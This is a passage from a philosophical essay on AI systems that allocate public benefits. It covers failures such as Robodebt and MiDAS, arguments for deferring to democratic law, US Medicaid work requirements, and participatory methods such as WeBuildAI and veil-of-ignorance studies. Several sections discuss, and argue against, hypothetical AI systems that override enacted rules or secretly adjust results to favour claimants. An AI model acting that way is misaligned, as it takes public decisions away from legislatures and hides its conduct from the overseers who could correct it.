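Even with an accurate model, most of this burden falls on honest people. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are false, and a model flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 180 false claims and 980 honest ones, so about 84% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. This may be acceptable if a flag leads to a quick phone call, but if it stops payments for a month, hundreds of honest people suffer something close to a punishment.

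The Dutch model seems closer to the identity criterion, which favours people's own group, than to desert, because being Bulgarian or 40 years old doesn't make anyone more or less deserving. Anyone who believes in desert should object to it as strongly as someone who believes in need.

Another, simpler reason to detect fraud is that it takes money meant for someone else. Gilman accepts that organised theft is now a serious problem. She cites an official estimate that criminals stole between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of what the programme paid out. In Britain, auditors suspected that 100,000 claims for Universal Credit advances in the first year and a half of online applications were fraudulent. An official who cares only about need would want to stop such theft, because it leaves less for people who cannot buy food.

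But such an official would also look for people who were getting too little, and she would keep paying claimants during a check unless there was strong evidence against them. A British case review can at least find that a claimant is due more money, whereas Robodebt was meant to find debts.

The critics are therefore right that fraud detection can change how a programme treats people in need, but they usually misdescribe the change. Michigan law already contained a principle of desert, because it reserved penalties for deliberate fraud, and MiDAS did not apply the limits set by that principle. In the Dutch programme, desert came from the work requirement that parliament had enacted, and the nationality score had nothing to do with whether a parent worked.

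### Mistakes and disagreements

Most of the cases involve a failure that no plausible view of desert or need would justify, along with a question on which reasonable people could still disagree.

| System | Failure that neither principle supports | Question that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts that did not exist | How far back to pursue real overpayments |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings without evidence of intent | How heavily to punish real fraud |
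| Dutch childcare benefit | Extra suspicion of foreign parents | How much to reclaim when proof is incomplete |
| UK advances model | Too many flags for people over 35 | How much delay to accept in order to stop fraud |
| Arkansas home care | Errors in coding medical conditions | How many hours each group should get |
| Serbia's social card | Funeral money counted as income | Which gifts and possessions should count |
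| South Africa's grant | Out-of-date records and loans counted as income | Where to set the income limit and the grant |

Few of the remaining questions involve a conflict between desert and need. How severely to punish fraud is one, since a harsh penalty can leave a guilty person without enough to live on. The Dutch repayment rule is another, for anyone who thinks careless parents deserve to lose something. The disputes in Arkansas and South Africa are mainly about how much need the public should pay to relieve. Two people who both reject desert entirely could disagree about whether Dobbs should get 32 hours or 56, or whether South Africa can afford another R139 billion a year.

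Disagreement about desert may still help explain why some of the mistakes lasted so long. If voters and ministers already suspect that many claimants cheat, a computer that finds hundreds of thousands of debts seems to confirm their suspicion, and they have less reason to ask how it calculated them. This is hard to prove, but it fits the Royal Commission's criticism of anti-welfare rhetoric.

Better engineering could have prevented most of the failures in the middle column, but it would have done much less for the Dutch mother with the missing €100. The tax authority and, until 2019, the country's highest administrative court supported the repayment rule that ruined families like hers, so a system that applied the law exactly as the courts then understood it would still have billed her €11,000.

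## The argument for deferring to democratic procedure

When the law is harsh, as it was for the Dutch mother, an AI system's designers might want the system to follow a better principle than the law's. The alternative is democratic deference, which means applying the distributive principle that a legitimate public procedure has chosen, even where another seems better. The argument for deference has four premises.

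1. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how much desert and need should count.
2. A benefit programme needs a common rule anyway.
3. A procedure that gives each person an equal say has a claim to obedience that nobody's private view of justice has.
4. AI systems and the companies that make them do not have that claim.

It would follow that an AI system that helps to distribute public benefits should apply the principle the procedure chose.

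John Rawls explains in *Political Liberalism* that reasonable people keep disagreeing because the evidence is complex and they weigh the same considerations differently, in part due to their life experiences. He was thinking mostly of religion and philosophy, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron extends the point to justice itself in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Waldron says that politics begins when people need to act together but disagree about what to do.

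The premise about equal say comes mainly from Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). Christiano argues that people are fallible and tend to favour their own interests, so if one person's idea of justice prevailed, everyone else could reasonably suspect that it served that person. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see. Someone who then ignores the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's.

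Rawls also argues that citizens should settle fundamental political questions with reasons that others can accept without sharing their religion or philosophy, an idea he calls public reason. Gabriel (2022) applies this to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that software that helps decide who gets welfare has become part of society's major institutions, so a company's private goals cannot justify using it. Developers should test such systems before deployment and explain them in non-technical language. They also have what Gabriel calls "duties of deployment", which require them to support just institutions and not subvert them.

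However, Gabriel supports only part of the argument for deference. He also thinks these systems should make the worst-off people at least as well off as any other possible design would. If a legislature voted to give long careers priority over hardship, that standard would conflict with the law. Waldron could reply that priority for the worst-off is one of the views people disagree about. Rawls did not count it among the constitutional essentials.

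### Unreasonable views and unequal votes

Some people who win votes are unreasonable. A legislator who thinks Roma families deserve less help than others is prejudiced, and nobody owes that prejudice respect. But legislators often support a rule for several reasons. According to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), supporters of a Medicaid work requirement see it as a way to keep benefits from people who don't deserve them and to save $300 billion over a decade. Some may also wrongly believe that most recipients are idle. If every official could disregard a law because some of its supporters were mistaken, there would be no common rule. Courts and elections are better places to challenge those reasons than a vendor's code, because both sides can see what is happening and reply.

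A more damaging objection is that people who depend on benefits rarely have an equal say. They vote less often than richer people, and some of them, including children and most noncitizen immigrants, cannot vote. Martin Gilens found in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that when poor and well-off Americans wanted different things, policy followed the well-off and had almost no relation to what the poor wanted. Other political scientists reply that the two groups agree on most questions, so the poor get what they want more often than Gilens's finding suggests. Christiano accepts that a minority that loses on every issue has less reason to obey democratic decisions.

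This weakens the authority of welfare law, but it doesn't transfer that authority to a software company, which claimants did not elect either. People who lose a vote can also try to change the law later. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 want to reverse the work requirements, though the president could veto a repeal. Until a repeal passes, an AI system that stopped applying the requirements because of the election would be acting on its own forecast of the law. A survey majority wouldn't justify stopping either, because the respondents weren't voting to make law.

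### Could an AI judge justice better?

An AI system would not be entitled to decide how benefits are allocated even if it could read every theory of justice and every claimant's file, which no legislator can do. The philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who claim power because of what they know, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His reply is strongest when the disagreement is about values. If a system knows that a county has almost no vacancies, it should tell the legislature, and most people could check the claim. There is no comparable way to check whether a year of work should count for more than a month of hunger.

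Critics also say, correctly, that obeying means taking a side. Software that ends the health coverage of someone who isn't working applies a rule based partly on desert, so its makers cannot call it neutral. But the argument for deference requires only that the people entitled to choose a side have chosen it. A developer who accepts this argument should be equally willing to build software for a programme that ignores work. Until 2025, federal law generally did not make Medicaid depend on work, so under the same argument, an AI system should not have penalised anyone for idleness.

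Deference also does not oblige a company to accept the contract. If it refuses publicly, the agency can look for another supplier and voters can hear the reasons. If it accepts and secretly adjusts the software to favour need, people outside the company cannot object because they do not know about the change.

### Work requirements for Medicaid and food aid

The American work requirements are a good test of deferring to democratic procedure because Congress clearly chose to make benefits conditional on work, and many people think it chose badly. A law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 introduced a national work requirement for Medicaid and extended SNAP's existing one.

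| | Medicaid | SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most adults aged 19 to 64 who have coverage through the programme's expansion | Adults up to 64 who are fit to work, now including those aged 55 to 64 and parents whose children are all 14 or older |
| Condition | 80 hours a month of work, community service or training, half-time study, or an income of $580 a month | 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or training |
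| Penalty | No coverage, but the person can reapply at any time | No more than three months of food aid in any 36 |
| Start | 1 January 2027, or earlier if a state chooses | In force in most places, and from 2027 in the rest |

On 13 November 2026 the government offered states a grace period for enforcing Medicaid work requirements. Landi (2026) reports in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* that states can test their systems until 30 June 2027 without refusing or ending coverage for people who would otherwise be eligible. States have until 11 December to decide. About a dozen have said they will use the grace period, but Iowa, which began its work requirements on 1 December, will not use it.

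Neither requirement is based on desert alone. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, lists exemptions for pregnant women, medically frail people, and people who care for a disabled person or a child under 14. The 26-year-old woman who quit her job is exempt from both requirements because her son is two, but she will have to meet them once he turns 14.

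The income test also measures effort badly. Its threshold is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, or $580 a month. Nadia works 40 hours a month at $15 an hour, earns $600 and passes. Joel works 70 hours at $7.25, earns $507.50, and has to find ten more hours of work, volunteering or study. The test uses household income, so Nadia's husband passes too, even if he does nothing. An AI system that tried to reward effort would favour Joel over Nadia's husband, but one that defers to democratic procedure must apply the rule and pass the husband.

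Earlier schemes show that results can differ greatly from what a legislature voted for. The federal government approved Medicaid work requirements in 13 states during Trump's first term, but only Arkansas and Georgia launched them. Arkansas at first accepted reports only through a website, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage in 2018 before a federal judge stopped the scheme the next year. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 that employment had not risen, and that more than 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Georgia began its scheme in 2023 and enrolled about 4,200 people in the first year, though it had expected 25,000.

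More recently, SNAP enrolment has fallen faster than official forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half between June 2025 and August 2026, and state officials blamed their own difficulty implementing the new rules. For Medicaid, Health Management Associates' *Work and Community Engagement and New Section 1115 Guidance* (2026) quotes an Urban Institute projection that enrolment among adults subject to the requirement could drop by 27% to 55% under the same statute, depending on how states carry it out.

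A system that removes people who work 80 hours because a form went missing is not deferring to Congress, even if some members knew about Arkansas and privately wanted the savings anyway. The Congressional Budget Office doesn't expect the requirement to raise employment meaningfully, as KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026) notes, so most of the savings must come from people losing coverage. But Congress enacted a list of people who keep their coverage, and everyone who works 80 hours is on it.

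### Who chose the details?

Even a detailed statute leaves many decisions open, and most of the people who make them are not legislators. The law that set Medicaid's work requirement exempts medically frail people and lists five kinds of qualifying condition. In June 2026 CMS added that the condition must also "significantly impair" a person's ability to meet the requirement. Congress had freed the agency from the usual duty to consult the public before making rules. CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) invited comments until 31 July, the day the rule took effect.

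Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued. On 29 October a federal judge blocked the added test, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026). He left in place two other limits on how people can prove frailty, including a ban on using diagnoses more than a year old. For nearly five months, then, "apply the law" could have meant applying either Congress's wording or the agency's stricter wording.

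States have to make further choices. Georgetown CCF's *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) points out that CMS declined to define a "disabling mental disorder" or specify how long medical travel must last to count as "extended". People in identical circumstances could keep coverage in one state and lose it in another. Waldron's argument is compatible with this variation when elected state officials make the choices openly, since a common rule need not be national.

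A choice about who should get benefits is much harder to defend when programmers make it. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that in a March 2026 survey, 32 states said they planned to use Medicaid claims data to identify frail people. Someone must then list the diagnosis codes that count. Anyone whose illness is missing from the list must prove it another way, and a new applicant may have no claims on file. The list therefore functions largely as a legal definition of frailty, but voters are unlikely ever to see it.

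Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home care algorithm, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. The state also had not projected how large the resulting cuts would be. The legislature cannot have authorised the algorithm's trade-off between severity and cost, because the state's own administration had never examined it.

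The objection that vague statutes make deference empty is partly right. Deference settles that Joel needs ten more hours and that Nadia's husband needs none, but law and official guidance leave open which diagnosis codes belong on the list. A vendor who fills that gap cannot claim to be obeying anyone. The agency should make the choice itself, publish it and accept responsibility for it.

### Himmelreich's objections

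Some people would rather involve the public directly in such choices. Johannes Himmelreich thinks this is usually a mistake. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to having more people take part in more decisions about AI:

- AI does not generally need the special kind of legitimacy that would require public participation.
- Participation duplicates institutions that already govern technology.
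- It uses a lot of time and money, which can itself create injustice.
- The public can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

The objection about legitimacy is weaker for benefits than for a film recommendation system, because a state that refuses someone medical coverage is exercising public power over her. The objection about the burden of participating is stronger, because hospital lobbyists can attend a Tuesday morning meeting about diagnosis codes more easily than people with two jobs can.

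Himmelreich's criticism does not count against democratic deference, because it has a different target. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises Elizabeth Seger's distinction between wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its benefits, and democratic control over decisions about it. A system can follow a statute even if none of the people it affects helped to design it. Himmelreich's point about duplication also presupposes that existing institutions have some authority, and he would improve democracy inside the agencies that carry out the law. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions. The disagreement over the list of diagnosis codes is narrower than it sounds. Himmelreich could accept a published list that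 an accountable official has to defend, while supporters of participation would also want patients to help write it.

### Cases of doubt

Suppose a woman looks after her niece every day while the girl's parents work. She is exempt as a family carer, but no payslip or database records the care she provides. Under the Medicaid rule, the state must check the data it already holds before asking her for anything. If the data don't show whether she is exempt, the state must send her a notice and give her 30 days to respond. During 2027 it may accept her signed statement. From 2028 it must ask for documents if they are reasonably available, but it may not refuse her solely because she can't produce documents that don't exist. CMS gives family carers as an example of people who probably have none.

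Software that treats an empty field as "no" would break this rule. To follow it, an AI system has to record "unknown" separately from "does not comply", ask the woman about her niece, and pass the case to a caseworker if her answer leaves real doubt. Medical frailty requires stricter proof, so the system cannot use one procedure for every exemption.

A claimant does not always get the benefit of the doubt. A man who says he works in a warehouse can probably get a payslip. If he sends nothing after the notice and the state still can't verify his hours or find another basis for coverage, it has to refuse him. A system that approved him because his case was sympathetic would replace Congress's rule.

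The hardest cases are those in which the rule is clear but its result makes little sense. States may excuse people who have recently been in hospital from the Medicaid requirement, but for new applicants they generally look at the month before the application. An uninsured woman who enters hospital in March and applies that month doesn't qualify for this exception, because she was not in hospital in February. If she applies in April she qualifies, but Medicaid won't cover the March bill unless she also met the requirement in February. The statute creates this problem, so the software can't fix it by interpreting the agency's rule more generously.

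The system can still help her a good deal within the law. The state judges medical frailty in the month of application, so the system should check whether the illness that put her in hospital also makes her medically frail. If it doesn't, the system should tell her what an April application would and would not cover, and report the pattern of such cases to the agency. Inventing an exception would help her today, but it would leave Congress unaware that its rule turns away people in hospital.

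No statute specifies the confidence level a model must reach. If a model estimates from a blurred timesheet that there is an 80% chance someone worked 80 hours, the state has to decide whether to approve, ask again or involve a caseworker. Georgetown CCF warns that federal audits may push states to demand too much proof. Indiana and New Hampshire have also chosen to check people every three months, which leaves only about one month of usable data between checks and makes requests for documents more likely.

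During the grace period, states have an unusual chance to measure these mistakes before they hurt anyone. A state could let its system make decisions until June without enforcing them, have caseworkers investigate a random sample of the people it would have cut off, and publish how many were working or exempt. If the figure were close to Arkansas's, even firm supporters of work requirements should want to delay enforcement.

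### Rights, subsistence and unlawful instructions

If democratic law deserves obedience because it treats people as equals, a majority can't use it to deny some people that status. Christiano holds that democratic authority ends when a legislature takes away basic liberties, the right to vote, or an economic minimum. Rawls considers a social minimum that covers basic needs a constitutional essential. Both therefore protect a minimum provision for need from ordinary majority voting.

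Waldron is more sceptical. He argues that people also disagree about rights, and that when judges disagree about them, they too take a vote, with far fewer voters. His argument is about who should have the last word, and he makes it only for societies with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to rights. An AI system doesn't have to settle that question. Where a country lets courts set laws aside, their judgments are part of the procedure the system should defer to. American courts have not found a general right to welfare in the Constitution, but in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Software that stopped payments before a hearing was offered would violate that requirement even if a statute allowed it.

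The three-month limit on food aid is closer to the boundary. Someone who has looked everywhere for work and cannot find a training place may end up without enough to eat. If Christiano and Rawls are right about the minimum, Congress has wronged that person. Even so, the software should not necessarily keep paying, because the agency might later demand the money back, leaving the person in debt as well as short of food. A better approach is to require a caseworker to look for every lawful exemption, and for other sources of food, before the payments stop. This protects the person less than a change in the law would, but it does not require a machine to spend public money without authority.

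Unlawful instructions are easier to handle in principle, because deferring to democratic procedure means following the law rather than whoever runs the agency. An Australian official who refused to issue a Robodebt bill based on averaged income would have been deferring to Parliament, whose law did not allow such bills. Similarly, an AI system should refuse an instruction to ignore proof that someone is exempt, and should report the instruction to a person with the power to act on it.

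In practice, it may be unclear whether a rule is lawful. The agency that wrote the frailty test considered it lawful, but 25 states disagreed. A vendor that disabled every rule it considered doubtful would be deciding legal disputes without hearing either side. A more cautious policy is to follow a published rule unless a court has blocked it or it plainly contradicts the statute, and to record which refusals depend on the rule. If a judge later strikes it down, the agency can find and reopen those cases without waiting for people to appeal.

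### Conscience in a million cases

Human officials have always had some freedom that the law did not give them. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the everyday decisions of teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively become public policy. A caseworker who thinks a deadline is cruel may pretend that a late form arrived on time. Many people would admire her, and might want an AI system to have a conscience too.

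An AI system that ignores a rule can affect far more claimants than a few caseworkers who do the same. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers each handle 1,000 cases, and 30 of them quietly ignore a rule. About 30,000 of the million claimants escape it. If one model handles every case and ignores the rule, all of them escape it, and the model's developer has in effect repealed the rule. But a model that always applies the rule also changes the outcome, because it applies the rule to the 30,000 claimants whom the caseworkers would have spared. If the legislature passed a harsh rule expecting officials to soften it, the rule would become harsher in practice than it was under the caseworkers.

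Part of a caseworker's freedom is lawful discretion, such as deciding what information is enough when a carer has no documents. A machine could exercise this discretion more consistently than 1,000 people, but once it treats every similar case alike, its practice has become a rule. The agency should then write the rule down and let people challenge it. That would also deal with a weakness of informal mercy, since caseworkers may find the lost forms of people they like but not those of people they distrust.

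The other part is conscience in the strict sense, a refusal to apply a law because it is wrong. An official who refuses can lose her job, and others can ask her to explain herself before they decide whether to follow her example. If a widely used model refuses, every agency that relies on it stops at once, and the company behind it has something close to a veto over legislation. There may still be instructions so unjust that no system should carry them out, as the laws of slavery were. Even then, the system should decline openly rather than pretend to comply while changing the results, and it should leave the cases to human officials, who can each decide whether to refuse as well.

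For ordinary disagreements about desert and need, the freedom to object should stay with people, who can use it only if the agency gives them time. A caseworker who must confirm an AI system's recommendation every two minutes has no time to consider whether it is right.

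## Using public judgement where the rules leave a gap

An agency cannot defer to the legislature on choices that the law leaves open, such as which diagnosis codes count as medical frailty or who comes first when a hardship fund runs low. It could ask the public instead, and researchers have tried several ways of turning public judgement into a rule that a computer can apply.

### Voting on who gets donated food

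412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Its staff used to choose each recipient, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly but worried that this would mean longer drives. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for the people involved to settle that trade-off.

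The researchers built 23 models of individual views, covering staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in facts such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A computer estimated how much weight the participant gave to each fact. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and chose whichever model represented them better.

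When a donation arrives, every model ranks the available recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings by giving points for each place. With three recipients, for example, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. An employee sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The system spread donations more evenly, lowering the Gini coefficient for the number of donations from 68 to 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. It also sent more food to poorer areas and slightly shortened the median trip, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Because this was a simulation, no volunteer had to accept the new trips.

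The votes were weighted unequally, with participants on average wanting the charity's staff to have 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part and shared that 46%, so each one's model counted about five times as much as the model of someone at a shelter or pantry. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally know nothing about how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations represented them.

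How the researchers asked for people's views also affected the answers. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote a scoring rule, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons.

Later projects have extended the idea. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens set some of the parameters of a formula that divides a budget between projects. Each participant then gets a receipt showing how the formula spent their virtual share. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the Borda rule to combine the rankings of many AI models that different people contributed. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, so collective control remains a proposal.

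### A rule designed to win votes

The food project combined rules that people already had in mind. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead had an AI system invent a rule that people would vote for. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

In the game, four players receive coins each round. One always gets 10, and the other three get equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players decide how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% and is then divided according to a rule. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, while the others have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

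| Rule for dividing the fund | Richest player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule is close to desert based on effort, since it rewards people for what they give relative to what they have. Its weakness is that the richest player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so she may stop contributing.

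The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained another network to design a rule that the simulated players would vote for. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival, and voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against shares in proportion to coins contributed, and 54.5% against shares in proportion to effort. It also won 62% against people the researchers had trained to divide the fund. The AI's rule resembled the effort rule but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

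Votes in this game are weak evidence about justice. Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a player's vote was how much each rule had paid that player relative to their starting coins. Also, nobody in the game was ill or hungry. A rule that pays almost nothing to people who contribute little may be popular among players who could all contribute, but it would be terrible for someone too sick to work. The researchers acknowledge that majority voting can harm minorities and deny that their results support "AI government".

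In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a later method that does not require researchers to choose the rival rules. It starts with a random rule and improves it through repeated rounds of human votes. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. They still consider such systems unready for sensitive matters like redistribution, and they note that voting alone leaves out deliberation.

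### Choosing without knowing your place

One way to reduce self-interest is to ask people to choose before they know how the choice will affect them. Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this approach with 2,508 participants.

Each participant harvested trees in a computer game as part of a group with three bots. Some positions offered far larger harvests than others. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant to follow: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the best positions. Some participants chose before learning their own position and others afterwards.

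In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the second study, the researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30% of the others.

The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no reliable effect. It was small, but the first study was about the same size and found a strong effect. Perhaps the phrase "most disadvantaged" had made people behind the veil think of fairness. If so, an agency could change the result by changing a label.

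These studies do not settle the choice between desert and need, because participants got their positions at random and nobody had earned a good one. An agency could adapt them by asking people to choose a rule as if they did not know whether they would be a worker with forty years of contributions or someone who has never been well enough to work. But participants would have to imagine being in these positions, and someone who has never claimed a benefit may not know what a wrongful refusal is like.

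### Juries on health priorities

A citizens' jury gives a small group time to hear witnesses and argue before reaching a conclusion. In 1996 a health authority in Cambridge and Huntingdon asked one to consider rationing. Most of its members at first sympathised with Child B, a girl to whom the authority had apparently refused a second bone marrow transplant, but after four days the jury had changed its mind. *Setting priorities* reports that jurors in Huntingdon first asked why elected or appointed bodies weren't making these decisions, which was a reasonable question, though they later gained confidence.

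Juries can also help design a ranking system. *Prioritising the elective care waiting list in Coventry and Warwickshire* (Patel, Sanichar and Beckett, Ipsos, 2022) describes one that a hospital trust in Coventry used while developing a way to prioritise patients waiting for planned treatment. Around 50 local people spent 12 hours over two weeks considering which factors should count besides waiting time and clinical condition, and they recognised how hard it was to define a fair outcome. *NICE Listens* (Thinks Insight & Strategy, 2024) describes a public dialogue for NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments. Participants wanted NICE to define need broadly and to be open about how it makes decisions.

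The most relevant result on desert comes from the Netherlands. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* compares participants' views before and after deliberation. Beforehand, four participants opposed paying for care that people needed because they had taken calculated risks, and another opposed paying when the cause was immoral behaviour. Afterwards, three still objected to paying when the cause was calculated risk-taking, but several participants now proposed funding programmes to help patients change their habits and show that they could take responsibility.

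The numbers are tiny, but a survey that asked only whether smokers should pay for their own treatment would not have produced that proposal. Perhaps few Dutch people want a strict rule. *Viewpoints among experts and the public in the Netherlands* cites an earlier study in which about 11% of the Dutch public supported a view that treated individual responsibility for health as important. The Dutch National Health Care Institute also concluded that adding a lifestyle criterion would probably not change which treatments the public system pays for.

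Public consultation has changed allocation rules. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of American kidney transplants, where patients, experts and advocates helped remake the ranking formula. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns, however, that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing.

AI might make deliberation cheaper. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements of their group's common ground to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) proposes an AI system that discusses a plan with each citizen before the group deliberates or votes. It also warns that simulated audiences do not necessarily reproduce the range of real people's preferences. An agency that replaced citizens with simulated ones could therefore miss the views of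 carers, whom contribution records also overlook.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Votes can conflict even if everyone votes honestly and understands the case. Suppose a person is due a benefit only if they are both needy and blameless, and three citizens consider one applicant.

| | Is she needy? | Is she blameless? | Should the agency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
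| Citizen 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Citizen 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each citizen's answers are consistent, yet a majority agrees that the applicant meets each condition and a majority opposes paying her. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Software trained on the citizens' answers about the conditions would pay her, while software trained on their final verdicts would refuse her.

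The agency has good reason to use the votes on the conditions. If it followed the verdicts, it could not tell the applicant which condition she had failed, because a majority thinks she meets each one. The votes on the conditions also help with the next case, in which an applicant might be clearly blameless but only doubtfully in need. But the agency would then make a payment that two of the three citizens oppose. If Citizen 2 expected this, he could falsely vote that the applicant isn't needy. The majority would then find that she fails that condition, and he would get the refusal he wanted.

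A better voting method would not remove the difficulty entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts all voters equally, and uses the votes on each question in the same way. The best response for a benefits agency is to treat the questions differently, by having people vote on the conditions for a payment and deriving the payment from the result. The agency should also keep factual questions out of the vote as far as possible. Citizens can help decide how cold a home must be for its occupant to count as needy, but the temperature of each home should be measured.

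The Borda rule can also conflict with a majority. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The shelter gets 6 points, the pantry 7 and the school 2, so the pantry wins, although three of the five models prefer the shelter. If the school is closed and drops out, the shelter beats the pantry by 3 points to 2. The winner therefore depends on whether the school is open, even though the school comes last when it is included.

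### Whose views should count for more?

Any vote also requires a decision about who takes part. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Participants in the first two read about AI systems that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but usually refuse more people wrongly. For each system, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

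| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful refusals that people accepted for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than other people did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

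In Britain, non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even though they were offered money for accurate predictions. On top of a £1.60 fee, participants who predicted the other group's ratings earned 3p for each of their 20 answers that fell within five points of the true average. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that having claimed another benefit, or knowing a claimant, made people's predictions more accurate. An official who once received a benefit should therefore not assume that she knows what claimants want.

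In the third study, Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did, even though they are the ones waiting. This may be because they fear a quick refusal more than a slow approval.

Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no statistically significant effect on their choices. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes this as a slight increase in trust, which is a generous interpretation. Appeals are valuable because they correct mistakes, but an agency should not expect them to increase claimants' trust.

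These differences are consistent but small, about six points out of 100. Claimants in the American study also predicted others less accurately than claimants in the British one, so the evidence that claimants understand other people better is not equally strong in both countries. The data are from 2022 and 2024. Every system in the first study made more wrongful refusals than staff, and people might respond differently to a system that made fewer. When the British study described an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as staff, participants leaned only slightly towards the staff, with an average rating of 45.4.

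An average can hide even a small difference between claimants and non-claimants. If a fifth of respondents are claimants and they rate AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants do, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. An agency that followed the overall average would mostly be following the views of people whose claims it will never decide.

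I think claimants' views should count for more on questions about how an agency handles claims, such as how many weeks of waiting are acceptable to avoid one wrongful refusal. They suffer most of the harm from a mistake, and other people predict their preferences badly. The case for giving their views more weight is weaker when the question is how much past contributions should count against need. Every citizen should have an equal say on that, because taxpayers fund the benefit, claimants have interests of their own, and claimants such as a retired worker and a young mother may want opposite rules.

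Any exact number of extra votes for claimants is hard to justify. An agency could instead publish claimants' answers separately and explain its decision whenever it follows the overall average over their answers. A jury could also reserve places for claimants, which would have given the people who eat 412 Food Rescue's donations at least some voice.

### Four conditions for a fair procedure

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed a different test in 1997. They were writing about health insurers that had to refuse some treatments although patients disagreed about which refusals were just. On their view, which they call accountability for reasonableness, a decision about priorities is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

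- Publicity: the organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
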